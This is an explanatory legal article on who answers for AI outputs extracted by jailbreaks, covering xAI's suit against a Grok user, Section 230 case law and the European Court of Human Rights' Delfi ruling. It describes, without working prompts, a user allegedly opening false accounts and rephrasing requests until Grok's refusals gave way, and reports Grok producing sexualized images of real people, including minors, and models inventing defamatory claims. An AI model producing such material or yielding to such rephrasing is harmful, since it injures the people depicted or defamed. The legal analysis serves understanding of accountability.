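# Liability for model outputs extracted through adversarial user prompting

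## What is a jailbreak, and who might answer for what it produces?

A jailbreak is one or more prompts written to make an AI model produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering, monitoring and banning accounts. They are put in place by the provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to users under its own name. A successful jailbreak can produce a sexual image of a real person, a libel, a copied article or dangerous instructions, and the person harmed is often not the user. The law on who is liable for that harm is unsettled. Courts and legislatures wrote most of the rules that might apply with newspapers, bookshops, internet forums and manufacturers in mind, and a company whose software generates new text and images on request only partly resembles each of these.

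On 14 July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, tried to settle the question of who is responsible by suing one of its users, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. South Carolina authorities had arrested Harwood in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors and tried to have Grok make them sexually explicit. Harwood had not publicly responded to the civil complaint when The Next Web published *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. The criminal case is separate.

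xAI's version of events is specific. Harwood allegedly opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. Grok refused, xAI says, and Harwood kept submitting altered prompts. The Next Web sums up the alleged method as rephrasing until something worked. So xAI does not deny that Grok can make this material. Its position is that the safeguards engaged and a determined man beat them, and it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", a phrase that Tech Brew picked out in *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

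The claim is for breach of contract. xAI's terms of service and acceptable use policy forbid undressing real people and sexualizing children, and xAI says Harwood broke both. It wants damages, an order keeping him off Grok, and a declaration that he violated the terms, as Maruf reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. It also wants the court to enforce an indemnity, which is Harwood's promise to cover xAI's losses, including the cost of lawsuits others bring over what he made. Techdirt, in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so he has nothing to pay under the indemnity yet.

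Reporters called this the first such suit, or one of the first. Microsoft sued in 2024 over abuse of an image generator, but Tech Brew points out that Microsoft accused those defendants of stealing access keys, and nobody accuses Harwood of hacking. xAI had also already sued the writer Ashley St. Clair over its terms, before the same Texas judge. But that dispute was about where she could sue xAI, as the docket summary in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) shows.

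It is hard to predict whether the contract theory will hold. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens do not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The ruling, in a privacy case, concerned the clause on where users may sue and does not bind Texas courts. But a user who never had fair notice of the terms could raise the same objection to the indemnity. Harwood may also default, as Corey Quinn, a reader, suggested in a comment under the Techdirt article. xAI could then win without any court hearing arguments against making individual consumers pay.

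### Three situations

Arguments about harmful outputs tend to run together three different situations.

A user may defeat working safeguards. This is a jailbreak proper, and it is what xAI says Harwood did.

A model may comply with a plain request. St. Clair alleges that people on X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to undress her in photographs, including some taken when she was 14, and that Grok did so. KTVZ reported her account in the winter of 2025–26, during a wave of such images. If her account is accurate, the users had no safeguard to get past.

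A model may also err when nobody wanted it to. In the *Wolf River* case, a company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, invented claims about the company that appeared nowhere else on the internet. The summary also cited sources that did not contain the claims, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They guess that the model associated his name with the crime because he writes academic articles about trade secrets.

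These situations differ in who chose the harm and who could have stopped it. Someone who defeats safeguards wanted the output and worked for it, and the provider can point to the precautions it took. Someone who asks plainly also wanted the output, but the provider has no precaution worth pointing to. When the model makes an error that nobody asked for, no user is to blame, so the injured person will try to hold the provider responsible.

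Musk's explanation of the Grok images in January 2026 shows how easily ordinary requests and jailbreaks can be confused. He blamed both "user requests" and "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts", according to a Verge report that techyes reposted as *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. Meanwhile, The Verge's reporters found it relatively easy to get revealing pictures from the Grok app with a free account.

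The difference between defeating a safeguard and simply making a request is also a matter of degree, and litigants will fight over it. If a little rewording gets past a filter, a plaintiff will say there was hardly a safeguard to defeat. Tech Brew found it unclear exactly what Grok's safeguards were, and the answer could determine whether Harwood defeated one or simply made a request. But a successful jailbreak does not by itself prove that the provider was careless. Henderson and colleagues note that models of this kind rarely come with any theoretical guarantee of safe outputs, so even a careful company should expect some attempts to succeed.

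Purpose matters too, since the same prompt can be an attack or part of the job of a "red team", a group of testers who try to break a model to find its faults. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, as the company behind Grok now calls itself, forbids jailbreaking and adversarial prompting. It allows people to circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have written consent. That version took effect on 14 August 2026, a month after xAI sued Harwood.

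### Who the defendants might be

The user is the obvious defendant. Users can be anonymous, though, or unable to pay, which is one reason why victims look further.

The developer that trained the model might also answer for what it produces. A class action that new plaintiffs joined in July 2026 names two developers, Musk's company and Stability AI, according to Michigan Public (2026).

A company other than the developer may deploy the model by building it into an app for its own customers. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for both the company that develops a system and the company that puts it on the market under its own name. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found it more useful to separate the two, and they add "downstream providers", which buy a model and resell access to it. The distinction matters after a jailbreak because the developer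 may have trained the model's refusals while the deploying company wrote the app's instructions or chose its filters, so each can blame the other. In the class action that Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced, lawyers for three victims allege that xAI also profited from Grok by licensing it to third-party apps.

The last party that might answer for the output is the platform where someone posts it. It may have had no part in making the image, but most of the damage may still happen there.

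One company can fill several of these roles. xAI develops Grok and runs X, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) describes Grok creating images and publishing them on X. The two services still have separate terms. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a person using Grok inside X is subject to X's terms instead.

The case depends as much on who was injured as on who is sued. Sometimes the user is harmed, as when a chatbot encourages him to injure himself, a danger that Henderson and colleagues discuss. The provider will argue that he accepted its terms, which disclaim a great deal of liability. If he also bypassed the safeguards to get the output, the provider will argue that he brought the harm on himself.

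The people in the photographs Harwood allegedly uploaded are third parties who never agreed to SpaceXSI's terms. Those terms limit the company's liability for emotional and reputational harm, but only toward people who accept them. If the company has to pay a third party, the contract can at most let it try to recover the money from its user, and it can't recover more than the user has. For this reason, most of the hard questions about jailbreaks concern third parties.

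### The roles the law offers

A publisher is liable for content as if it were the publisher's own statement, even without prior notice, as when a newspaper prints a reader's libellous letter. Online, the old test was editorial control. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of a user's message because Prodigy screened its message boards with software and had "Board Leaders" remove posts that broke its guidelines (Congressional Research Service, *Liability for Content Hosts*). By that reasoning, a provider's safeguards would count against it, since every filter is more evidence of control. Congress thought the ruling created a perverse incentive and passed Section 230 in 1996 to undo the ruling.

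A distributor is liable for another person's content only once it knows, or has reason to know, that the content is unlawful. Bookshops are the standard example, because nobody expects a bookseller to have read every book in stock. In the United States, distributor liability has largely disappeared online because courts have read Section 230 as barring claims against distributors as well as publishers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022).

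An intermediary carries or stores what others write, and legal systems differ in how they treat it. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, 2024). An information content provider is anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the content. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone libelled on Twitter can sue the person who wrote the post, but a court would probably have to dismiss a suit against Twitter unless Twitter had helped to develop it. The EU's hosting exemption is less generous, because a host loses protection if it knows of unlawful content and fails to act promptly. Both rules assume that somebody else supplied the content, which is in dispute when the content comes from a chatbot.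 SpaceXSI's terms count Grok's output as "User Content" and make the user responsible for it, but a court need not accept that when the claim comes from someone who isn't a party to those terms.

A product's maker is liable for harm caused by the way it designed, built or described the product. The claim may be in negligence, for failing to take reasonable care, or in strict liability, which applies however much care the maker took. In either case, it matters less who "spoke". The plaintiffs represented by Lieff Cabraser, for example, allege that xAI knowingly designed and marketed an image generator without the preventive measures standard in the industry. Such claims are becoming common. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) that many plaintiffs in the first wave of chatbot cases rely on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

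Three terms recur across these roles. Notice is a communication to a company about particular unlawful content or a particular danger. Control is the practical power to prevent, change or remove the content. Knowledge is actual when a company knows a fact, and constructive when it ought to have known it.

The same evidence can bear on all of them. In the Harwood complaint, xAI reports that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that collects reports of child abuse material. xAI offers these figures as proof that it enforces its rules. A plaintiff could use them to argue that xAI knew what people were doing with Grok and had the means to intervene. The Next Web interprets the figures as showing both that xAI's filtering works and how much material it has to filter.

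Suppose a user jailbreaks a model into writing that a named woman committed fraud, and then posts the text. If the law treats the provider as a publisher, she can sue without first complaining to it, although American libel law usually requires her to prove some degree of fault. If the provider is a distributor, she has to show that it knew or had reason to know of the libel. The provider can then wait for a complaint, which will normally arrive after the user has the text. If the provider is an intermediary under Section 230, it is not liable for the libel even if it ignores her complaint, and she can sue only the user. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* raises this prospect for people defamed by AI outputs.

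Product law, where it covers this kind of injury at all, assesses the model as it was on the day the provider released it, so the provider cannot wait for a complaint before acting. In negligence, the injured person must prove that a reasonable provider would have had better safeguards. In strict liability, she must prove a defect and the harm it caused, and the provider's care is no defence.

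## Does Section 230 protect a provider whose model was jailbroken?

Section 230 probably does not protect the provider if the model generated the part of the output that makes it unlawful. As of August 2026, no court had settled this question, and the law firm Crowell & Moring described the status of generative features as an issue of first impression in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A court would normally address the question early, because a provider protected by Section 230 wins a libel or negligence case however weak its safeguards were.

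### The problem Congress faced

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for Rumorville, a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded to one of CompuServe's forums. A competitor claimed the newsletter had defamed it. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it, and the court compared the company to a library or newsstand, a distributor that neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements. Prodigy, which screened its message boards, lost in *Stratton Oakmont* (1995). After these rulings, a lawyer might well have advised an online service to stop reviewing what its users wrote.

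In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described Section 230 as protecting services that moderate third-party content in good faith. That description fits Prodigy, whose users wrote the messages, better than it fits a company whose own model generated the text.

### The text and its exceptions

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains two protections. Paragraph (c)(1) bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service from liability for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Paragraph (c)(2) is most obviously useful to an AI company when a user sues because the model refused a request or the company closed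 an account. It is much less help against a victim who complains about what the model produced.

Most of the argument about AI concerns the definition of an information content provider in paragraph (f)(3), which covers anyone responsible for content "in whole or in part". Because partial responsibility is enough, a court can find that both the user who jailbroke the model and the AI company were content providers for the output.

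Section 230(f)(4) extends the statute to makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganize or translate it. A provider can argue that it qualifies because a language model merely digests and reorganizes its training text.

Under subsection (e), Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, including the statutes on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, or on intellectual property law. A publisher can therefore bring a copyright claim if a user extracts its articles from a model. The Ninth Circuit also lists exceptions for communications privacy and some sex trafficking cases. State law can be enforced only where it is consistent with Section 230. Libel and negligence are mostly state law, so the defence matters greatly to people depicted in jailbroken images and stories.

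### Claims that treat a service as a publisher

Courts often use the three conditions for Section 230 protection that the Ninth Circuit set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from another information content provider. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted false Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs. She said that a Yahoo executive promised to have the profiles removed and that Yahoo then did nothing until she sued.

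Her claim that Yahoo had carelessly left the profiles up failed, because deciding whether to remove someone's post is what a publisher does. But her claim based on the promise survived, because Yahoo's duty to keep its word did not depend on its being a publisher. An AI company that promises a particular victim that it will stop its model from producing images of her could face the same kind of claim, regardless of who counts as the creator of the images.

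The rule that notice makes no difference comes from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an unknown person posted messages on AOL advertising T-shirts with slogans that glorified the attack, and gave Kenneth Zeran's name and telephone number. The trial judge, Ellis, called this a malicious hoax. Furious strangers rang Zeran, some with death threats. According to Chief Judge Wilkinson's opinion, Zeran complained that AOL was too slow to remove the messages, refused to post retractions and failed to screen for new ones.

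Zeran argued that Section 230 ruled out only publisher liability, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the messages. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. It treated distributors as one kind of publisher and held that the statute bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions" (quoted in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*). The judges also feared that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete anything anyone complained about.

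Not everyone accepts this reading. *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique published by FindLaw, accuses the court of finding a broad free speech purpose in a provision that Congress designed to encourage screening. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) reports that seven Fifth Circuit judges dissented in 2023 when their court refused to reconsider its own broad reading. They believed Section 230 leaves room for distributor liability and design defect claims. The European Court of Human Rights has also been more willing to accept liability, in *Delfi* and *Sanchez*. But American courts still usually follow the *Zeran* decision.

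Courts have split most clearly on design claims. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that MySpace should have had basic measures to stop sexual predators from contacting children, because it saw the claim as another way of blaming MySpace for publishing users' messages. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a design claim proceed. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and three young men died in a crash after their car had passed 100 miles an hour. Their parents alleged that the filter encouraged speeding. Their claim concerned Snap's design of its product and did not depend on the content of anyone's message.

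A claim over a jailbroken model resembles *MySpace* because the harm comes through content, and *Lemmon* because the company built the thing that produced it.

### Content that comes from someone else

The harder condition for AI companies to meet is that another content provider supplied the information. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people looking for rooms. To register, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from answers the site had written. A housing group sued for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the answers because it required them and wrote the options. The site kept its protection for an open box marked "Additional Comments", even where users filled it with discriminatory remarks.

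Courts took the material contribution test from this case. A service develops content if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Generally improving the content isn't enough, and neither is supplying a "neutral tool", such as a search box, that a user turns to an unlawful purpose. The judges gave the example of a website editor who receives a message saying that a man did not steal a piece of art, and deletes the word "not". The edit creates the libel, so the website loses its protection.

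A company can also develop content without changing it. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), which Ryan discusses, a website sold private telephone records. The Tenth Circuit found the company responsible because it paid researchers to get records it knew the law protected.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website that invited gossip, and reversed a jury's award of damages. Users of TheDirty.com had posted sexual allegations about Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader. The man who ran the site chose which posts to publish and added his own remarks. The court refused to treat encouraging libel as developing it, because anyone who disliked a website's tone could then threaten it with a suit. Users had written the statements Jones complained of, and the site had not contributed to what made them defamatory.

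In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's "For You Page" showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The trial court dismissed her mother's case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived it, reasoning that TikTok's choice of what to show her was TikTok's own expression, even though other users had made the videos. If that is right, a company whose model generates the material itself has an even weaker claim to protection. However, two other appeals courts had protected recommendation systems in 2019, in *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*.

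### A jailbroken answer under the test

In the earlier example, a jailbroken model produced a false story of fraud about a woman. Suppose she sues the provider for libel in a state that follows *Barnes*.

An online chatbot almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service. The only real doubt, which Henderson and colleagues raise, concerns models that people download and run offline. Even then, they think a developer could qualify by adding a small online function.

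Her libel claim also treats the provider as a publisher or speaker, because she has to prove publication. If she sues over poor safeguards instead, the provider can cite *MySpace*. It can also argue that under the Ninth Circuit's formula, Section 230 bars a claim that would oblige a service to "monitor third-party content", and that watching for jailbreaks means monitoring what users type. The prompts can fairly be called third-party content, but her complaint is about the output, so the argument succeeds only if the output also counts as the user's content.

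Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared ChatGPT to the open comment box in *Roommates.com* because it produces nothing until a user types something, it doesn't invite unlawful requests, and OpenAI trains it to refuse them. She also cited rulings that protected Google's automatic summaries of search results because the underlying information came from other people's websites. In a reply to a reader, Miers conceded that this comparison with remixed web content wasn't her strongest argument. She thought it was better to argue that whoever writes the query is the original creator.

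The argument that the user created the output fits jailbreaks better than ordinary errors. A jailbreaker at least wanted the output, whereas someone who asks an innocent question and gets back a made-up accusation of a crime has not created that accusation in any normal sense.

Miers also warned that without Section 230, people could bait a chatbot into unlawful answers and then sue over them. Libel law already limits this tactic, because a statement that only the plaintiff has seen doesn't damage the plaintiff's reputation. The concern is more serious when the plaintiff can show that other people read the statement.

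The main objection is that the model generated the words. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He borrowed that language from paragraph (f)(4) and concluded that such output is not protected. Lawyers often quote the remark, but it has no legal force, and Gorsuch was testing a lawyer's position, which he immediately asked everyone to assume was right. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has taken the same view of ChatGPT without that qualification, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*.

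In a 2023 paper that Reason quotes, law professor Eugene Volokh objects that if the company is immune and a chatbot can't be sued, the law would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". This objection is strong for a model's spontaneous errors but weaker for a jailbreak, since the libeled person can at least sue the user.

Ryan, a litigator, also considers what a provider does before the model answers a prompt. The provider selects and labels training data, designs the model and tunes it, and he thinks a court could treat those choices as "development" of content even where other people wrote the training data. He expects some limited functions, such as displaying or translating what others wrote, to keep their protection.

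Henderson and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the company built the system. They place models on a range from search engine to creative engine. A system that only quotes other websites word for word will usually be protected, unless the way it cuts the quotation changes the meaning. They describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from a medical site's list of things not to do. A system that retrieves sources and paraphrases them is harder to classify, because it can add claims that appear in none of the sources. A language model that simply generates new text will often get no protection. A website that merely hosts another firm's model probably has a good defence, but the firm that made the model may not.

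On this view, the woman would probably overcome the Section 230 defence if the chatbot had generated the fraud story as new text. If it had copied the story from somebody's blog, she would probably lose, and the blogger would be the person to sue.

### Does the user's effort make a difference?

A provider will argue that the jailbreak shows its tool was neutral. Roommates.com demanded unlawful answers, and Accusearch paid for unlawful records. A provider with working safeguards tried to prevent unlawful output, and the user had to bypass them to get it.

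*Dirty World* weakens this argument, even though the website won. The court held that the site did not become the developer of defamatory posts by encouraging them, because users had still written them. By the same logic, a provider's efforts to discourage defamatory output should not make the user the sole author of text the user did not write. Responsibility depends on who supplied the unlawful part of the content, and a company can supply it unintentionally.

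The contents of the prompt should therefore matter more than the effort that went into it. If the user writes out the whole accusation and has the jailbroken model correct the grammar, the libel came from the user, and the provider resembles an editor who fixes the spelling. Henderson and colleagues likewise think that a model behaves more like a platform when it reuses material from the prompt. But if the user asks only for a damaging story, the libel consists of details the model supplied, such as the bank, the missing sum and an invented quotation from the police. Similarly, the user may upload an ordinary photograph, but the model generates the naked body that makes the picture unlawful.

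The words "in whole or in part" support the same conclusion. A user who works hard at a jailbreak becomes more responsible for the result, but under the statute this does not make the company less responsible.

By January 2026, Miers had changed her position, telling Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so providers are at least partial creators and fall outside Section 230. Yet she also found it "hard to justify" liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. These views are compatible because the second concerns fault, which a court can consider when it decides whether the provider was negligent, after the Section 230 defence has failed. Ryan lists jailbreaking among many facts that might affect the Section 230 analysis itself, but he does not explain how much weight it should carry or which side it should favour.

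A company might weaken its Section 230 defence by trying to prevent harm, the same problem that *Stratton Oakmont* raised. Henderson and colleagues point out that when a company hires people to write example answers and refusals for training, the output starts to look more like the company's own speech. Relying on ratings from ordinary users would be legally safer but technically worse. Henderson and colleagues suggest reading paragraph (c)(2) broadly, so that a good-faith effort to remove false speech never leaves a company worse off than if it had done nothing.

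Their concern was theoretical in 2023, but Crowell & Moring now gives clients similar advice. The firm tells companies that want to preserve the defence to avoid prompt design and default settings that steer outputs according to their content, which is what refusal training does. It also recommends documenting guardrails against invented answers, and it is not obvious how a company could fully follow both pieces of advice. The conflict matters mainly for products that still have a realistic claim to protection, such as search summaries. If a chatbot's new text falls outside Section 230 anyway, its provider loses no protection by training it to refuse.

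### Rulings on generative tools

The few decisions so far come from trial courts in California and concern social networks that added AI to their services. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court held that X did not lose Section 230's protection by using generative AI to moderate content. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found no authority for the opposite view. The ruling helps a provider that uses a model to screen for abuse, but it has little bearing on text that a model generates for a user.

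In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his likeness. He alleged that Meta's advertising software had helped shape them. The court declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because whether Meta had contributed enough to the advertisements was a question of fact.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, is the nearest thing to a ruling on jailbreaks. The plaintiffs lost money to an investment scam advertised on Meta's platforms, and alleged that the scammers had made the advertisements with Meta's generative tools. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, three lawyers who analysed the decision, the court treated the advertisements as potentially Meta's own creation. The court gave the example of a scammer who asks for an advertisement promising enormous weekly returns. If the tool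 then produces new sales language about escaping life from payday to payday, the scammer did not come up with that language and, in the judge's words, "it was all Meta".

The court looked at who had produced the fraudulent words, even though the scammers in this example had an unlawful purpose that Meta did not share. That weakens any defense based on the jailbreaker's intentions. But the court distinguished words that a user explicitly requests from words that the user merely inspires, so a provider may still have an argument where the prompt dictated the unlawful content. The lawyers' account does not suggest that the scammers had to defeat any safeguards, so a provider could also try to distinguish *Bouck* on that ground.

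Baran and colleagues think the court went further than it had to, because it could have found that Meta materially contributed to the advertisements without calling Meta their creator. They consider the difference "monumental" because they think contribution leads to liability for aiding someone else's wrong, which requires knowledge or intent, while a creator is liable directly. The difference matters less for Section 230 itself, since either finding defeats the defence. What the plaintiff must then prove depends on the claim. For example, a false advertising claim under federal law does not require intent, whereas libel normally requires fault.

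The judge in *Bouck* had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and no other court has to follow the decision. Baran and colleagues also cite *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, for the rule that AI tools which merely increase engagement with advertisements do not remove the Section 230 defence.

Some AI companies have not raised Section 230 as a defence. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan (2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*) that it did not raise the defence. He took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work. But companies can have tactical reasons for leaving arguments out, and Furlong's side had an interest in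 that interpretation.

### A defence that may come late

Even a provider with a good Section 230 argument may now wait years for an appeals court to hear it. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. The case arose from thousands of claims that social networks are addictive and harm young people. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately after a trial judge let some of the claims continue despite Section 230. More than 3,000 lawsuits can now go ahead, according to CTV News' *US appeals court allows thousands of lawsuits against social media companies*.

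In federal court, a losing party normally has to wait for the final judgment before it appeals. A narrow exception covers rulings that finally settle an important issue, separate from the merits, which an appeal at the end could not put right. A government official with immunity from suit can use the exception because a trial would destroy the official's right not to be tried. A company with a defence to liability has to wait because it can still win on appeal after the trial.

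Meta relied on a sentence in subsection (e) providing that "[n]o cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that if the second half already prevents liability, the first half must prevent lawsuits. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the court, answered that Congress might have meant the first half to cover suits for court orders and the second to cover damages, or might have repeated itself out of caution. She noted that when Congress wants to give immunity from suit, it says so plainly, as it has in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to decide the question, had reached the same result in 2016.

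EFF strongly objected to the ruling. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that small services, unlike Meta, can't afford years of litigation and will delete lawful posts at the first threat of a lawsuit. She faults the judges for passing over a passage in *Roommates.com*, where a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles".

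Mike Masnick made a similar case in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, arguing that the law's value is that it ends weak cases early. Roommates.com, for example, lost part of its Section 230 defence in 2008, then spent four more years in court before it won on other grounds. Masnick also cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the statute and says Congress added the words about causes of action late in the drafting to make clear that it meant to prevent litigation. Nguyen had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same change, because the official report called it a minor modification.

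The critics are persuasive about cost, but they have less support on the narrower question of appeals. Masnick concedes that no earlier court had squarely held that companies may appeal immediately. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230, although the critics' warnings can give the opposite impression. A company that loses can also ask permission to appeal early, but the trial judge refused Meta's request to do so on a related order.

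The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling for the same reason EFF disliked it. EPIC argues that companies try hard to avoid discovery, when they must hand over internal documents. In a jailbreak case, those documents could include test results showing how often the safeguards failed and messages about whether to fix them. *Forrest* suggests that a provider's contribution to an output is often a question of fact, which a judge can't easily decide from the complaint alone. A provider in California can therefore expect many such cases to reach discovery, and it may prefer to settle first.

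### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could end the uncertainty by excluding AI from Section 230, but the main attempt failed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023. Nolan reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection. When the Ninth Circuit listed the exceptions to Section 230 in August 2026, none was for AI.

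Both sides can cite the bill's failure. Henderson and colleagues noted that the existence of such a bill suggests Section 230 might otherwise protect AI. But the bill's sponsors described it as a clarification, and a legislature may decline to clarify a law for many reasons. Courts generally give little weight to bills that never passed.

The bill was also broad. It would have removed the defence from claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, according to American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. Read literally, "use" could cover a forum that relies on AI to moderate its users' posts, the practice that remained protected in *Ryan v. X*.

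American Action Forum, a think tank, also describes the opposite approach, in which Congress would declare that companies are not liable for content that users direct their models to generate. It doubts that either extreme is wise and prefers laws aimed at particular harms, such as deepfakes. Miers wants a new immunity designed for generative AI and its mixed authorship. If Congress protected companies from liability for whatever users direct a model to produce, they would still be liable for the model's spontaneous errors, but the woman in the jailbroken fraud story could sue only the user who requested it.

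## When does the European Court of Human Rights allow liability for other people's words?

Congress can raise or lower the liability of AI companies within the limits of the US Constitution. European governments must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether they have. It has allowed a state to make a news website pay damages for readers' clearly unlawful comments, even though the website deleted them on the day the victim complained. American courts have ruled out that result since *Zeran*. The European Court has, however, ruled against states that imposed liability for milder comments.

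### What the Court decides

The Court hears complaints against states, normally after the national courts have finished with a case, and does not itself hold companies liable. If a national court orders a website's operator to pay for a user's libel, the operator can complain that the state breached Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. If the national court rejects the libel claim, the person who brought it can complain under Article 8, which protects private life. The Court has held that Article 8 covers reputation when an attack on it is serious enough.

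Article 10 protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". A state may restrict that freedom only through a law clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and only for a legitimate aim, such as protecting the rights of others. The restriction must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it must answer a pressing social need and go no further than that need justifies. Most cases about online comments depend on whether the restriction was necessary.

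The Court leaves national authorities some room for judgment, which it calls the "margin of appreciation". The margin is usually wide when a national court weighs one person's expression against another's reputation, because the Court gives both rights equal respect. If the national court has weighed them properly, the Court requires strong reasons to substitute its own view.

The Court's judgments therefore limit when states may impose liability, and leave states to choose their own rules within those limits. A ruling that Estonia may hold a website liable for certain comments does not oblige Latvia to do the same. Whether a company is liable depends on national law, and the Court's judgments help show whether that law exceeds the limits.

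### Delfi v. Estonia

The main judgment on readers' comments is the European Court of Human Rights' *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015). In January 2006 Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news websites, reported that a ferry company had destroyed a planned ice road, a public road across the frozen sea. The article was balanced and lawful, but about twenty of the 185 comments under it abused or threatened L., the ferry company's controlling shareholder. One reader wanted him in an oven, and another combined antisemitic abuse with the wish that he would burn in his own ship.

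Delfi received about 10,000 comments a day, mostly under pseudonyms, and its software published them automatically. The site told readers that commenters were responsible for what they wrote. It banned threats and insults, automatically deleted comments containing certain obscene words, and had a button for reporting others. L.'s lawyers complained on 9 March, about six weeks after the comments appeared, and demanded roughly €32,000. Delfi deleted the comments the same day and refused to pay.

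The first Estonian court to hear the case dismissed it because it thought Estonia's version of the EU's rules for hosts protected Delfi. The higher courts disagreed. They considered Delfi more than a technical service because it invited comments and profited from them, so they treated it as a publisher. L. received €320.

Delfi complained that Estonia had breached Article 10. The Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the Court's most important cases, found no breach by 15 votes to 2. It weighed four factors: the context of the comments, the measures Delfi had taken, the commenters' own liability, and the consequences for Delfi.

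On context, the Court stressed that Delfi was a professional business that wanted comments because they attracted visitors and therefore advertising revenue. Once a reader had posted a comment, only Delfi could change or delete it. The Court also counted Delfi's rules against abusive comments, and its power to enforce them, as signs of control. A New York court had ruled against Prodigy for a similar reason in 1995.

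The Court accepted that Delfi's measures showed it had not wholly neglected its duty to avoid harm. This reasoning differs from *Stratton Oakmont* because it lets a website improve its legal position by moderating well. But Delfi's word filter had missed plain threats, which had stayed up for six weeks. The judges thought a large company could find such comments more easily than a victim could monitor the internet.

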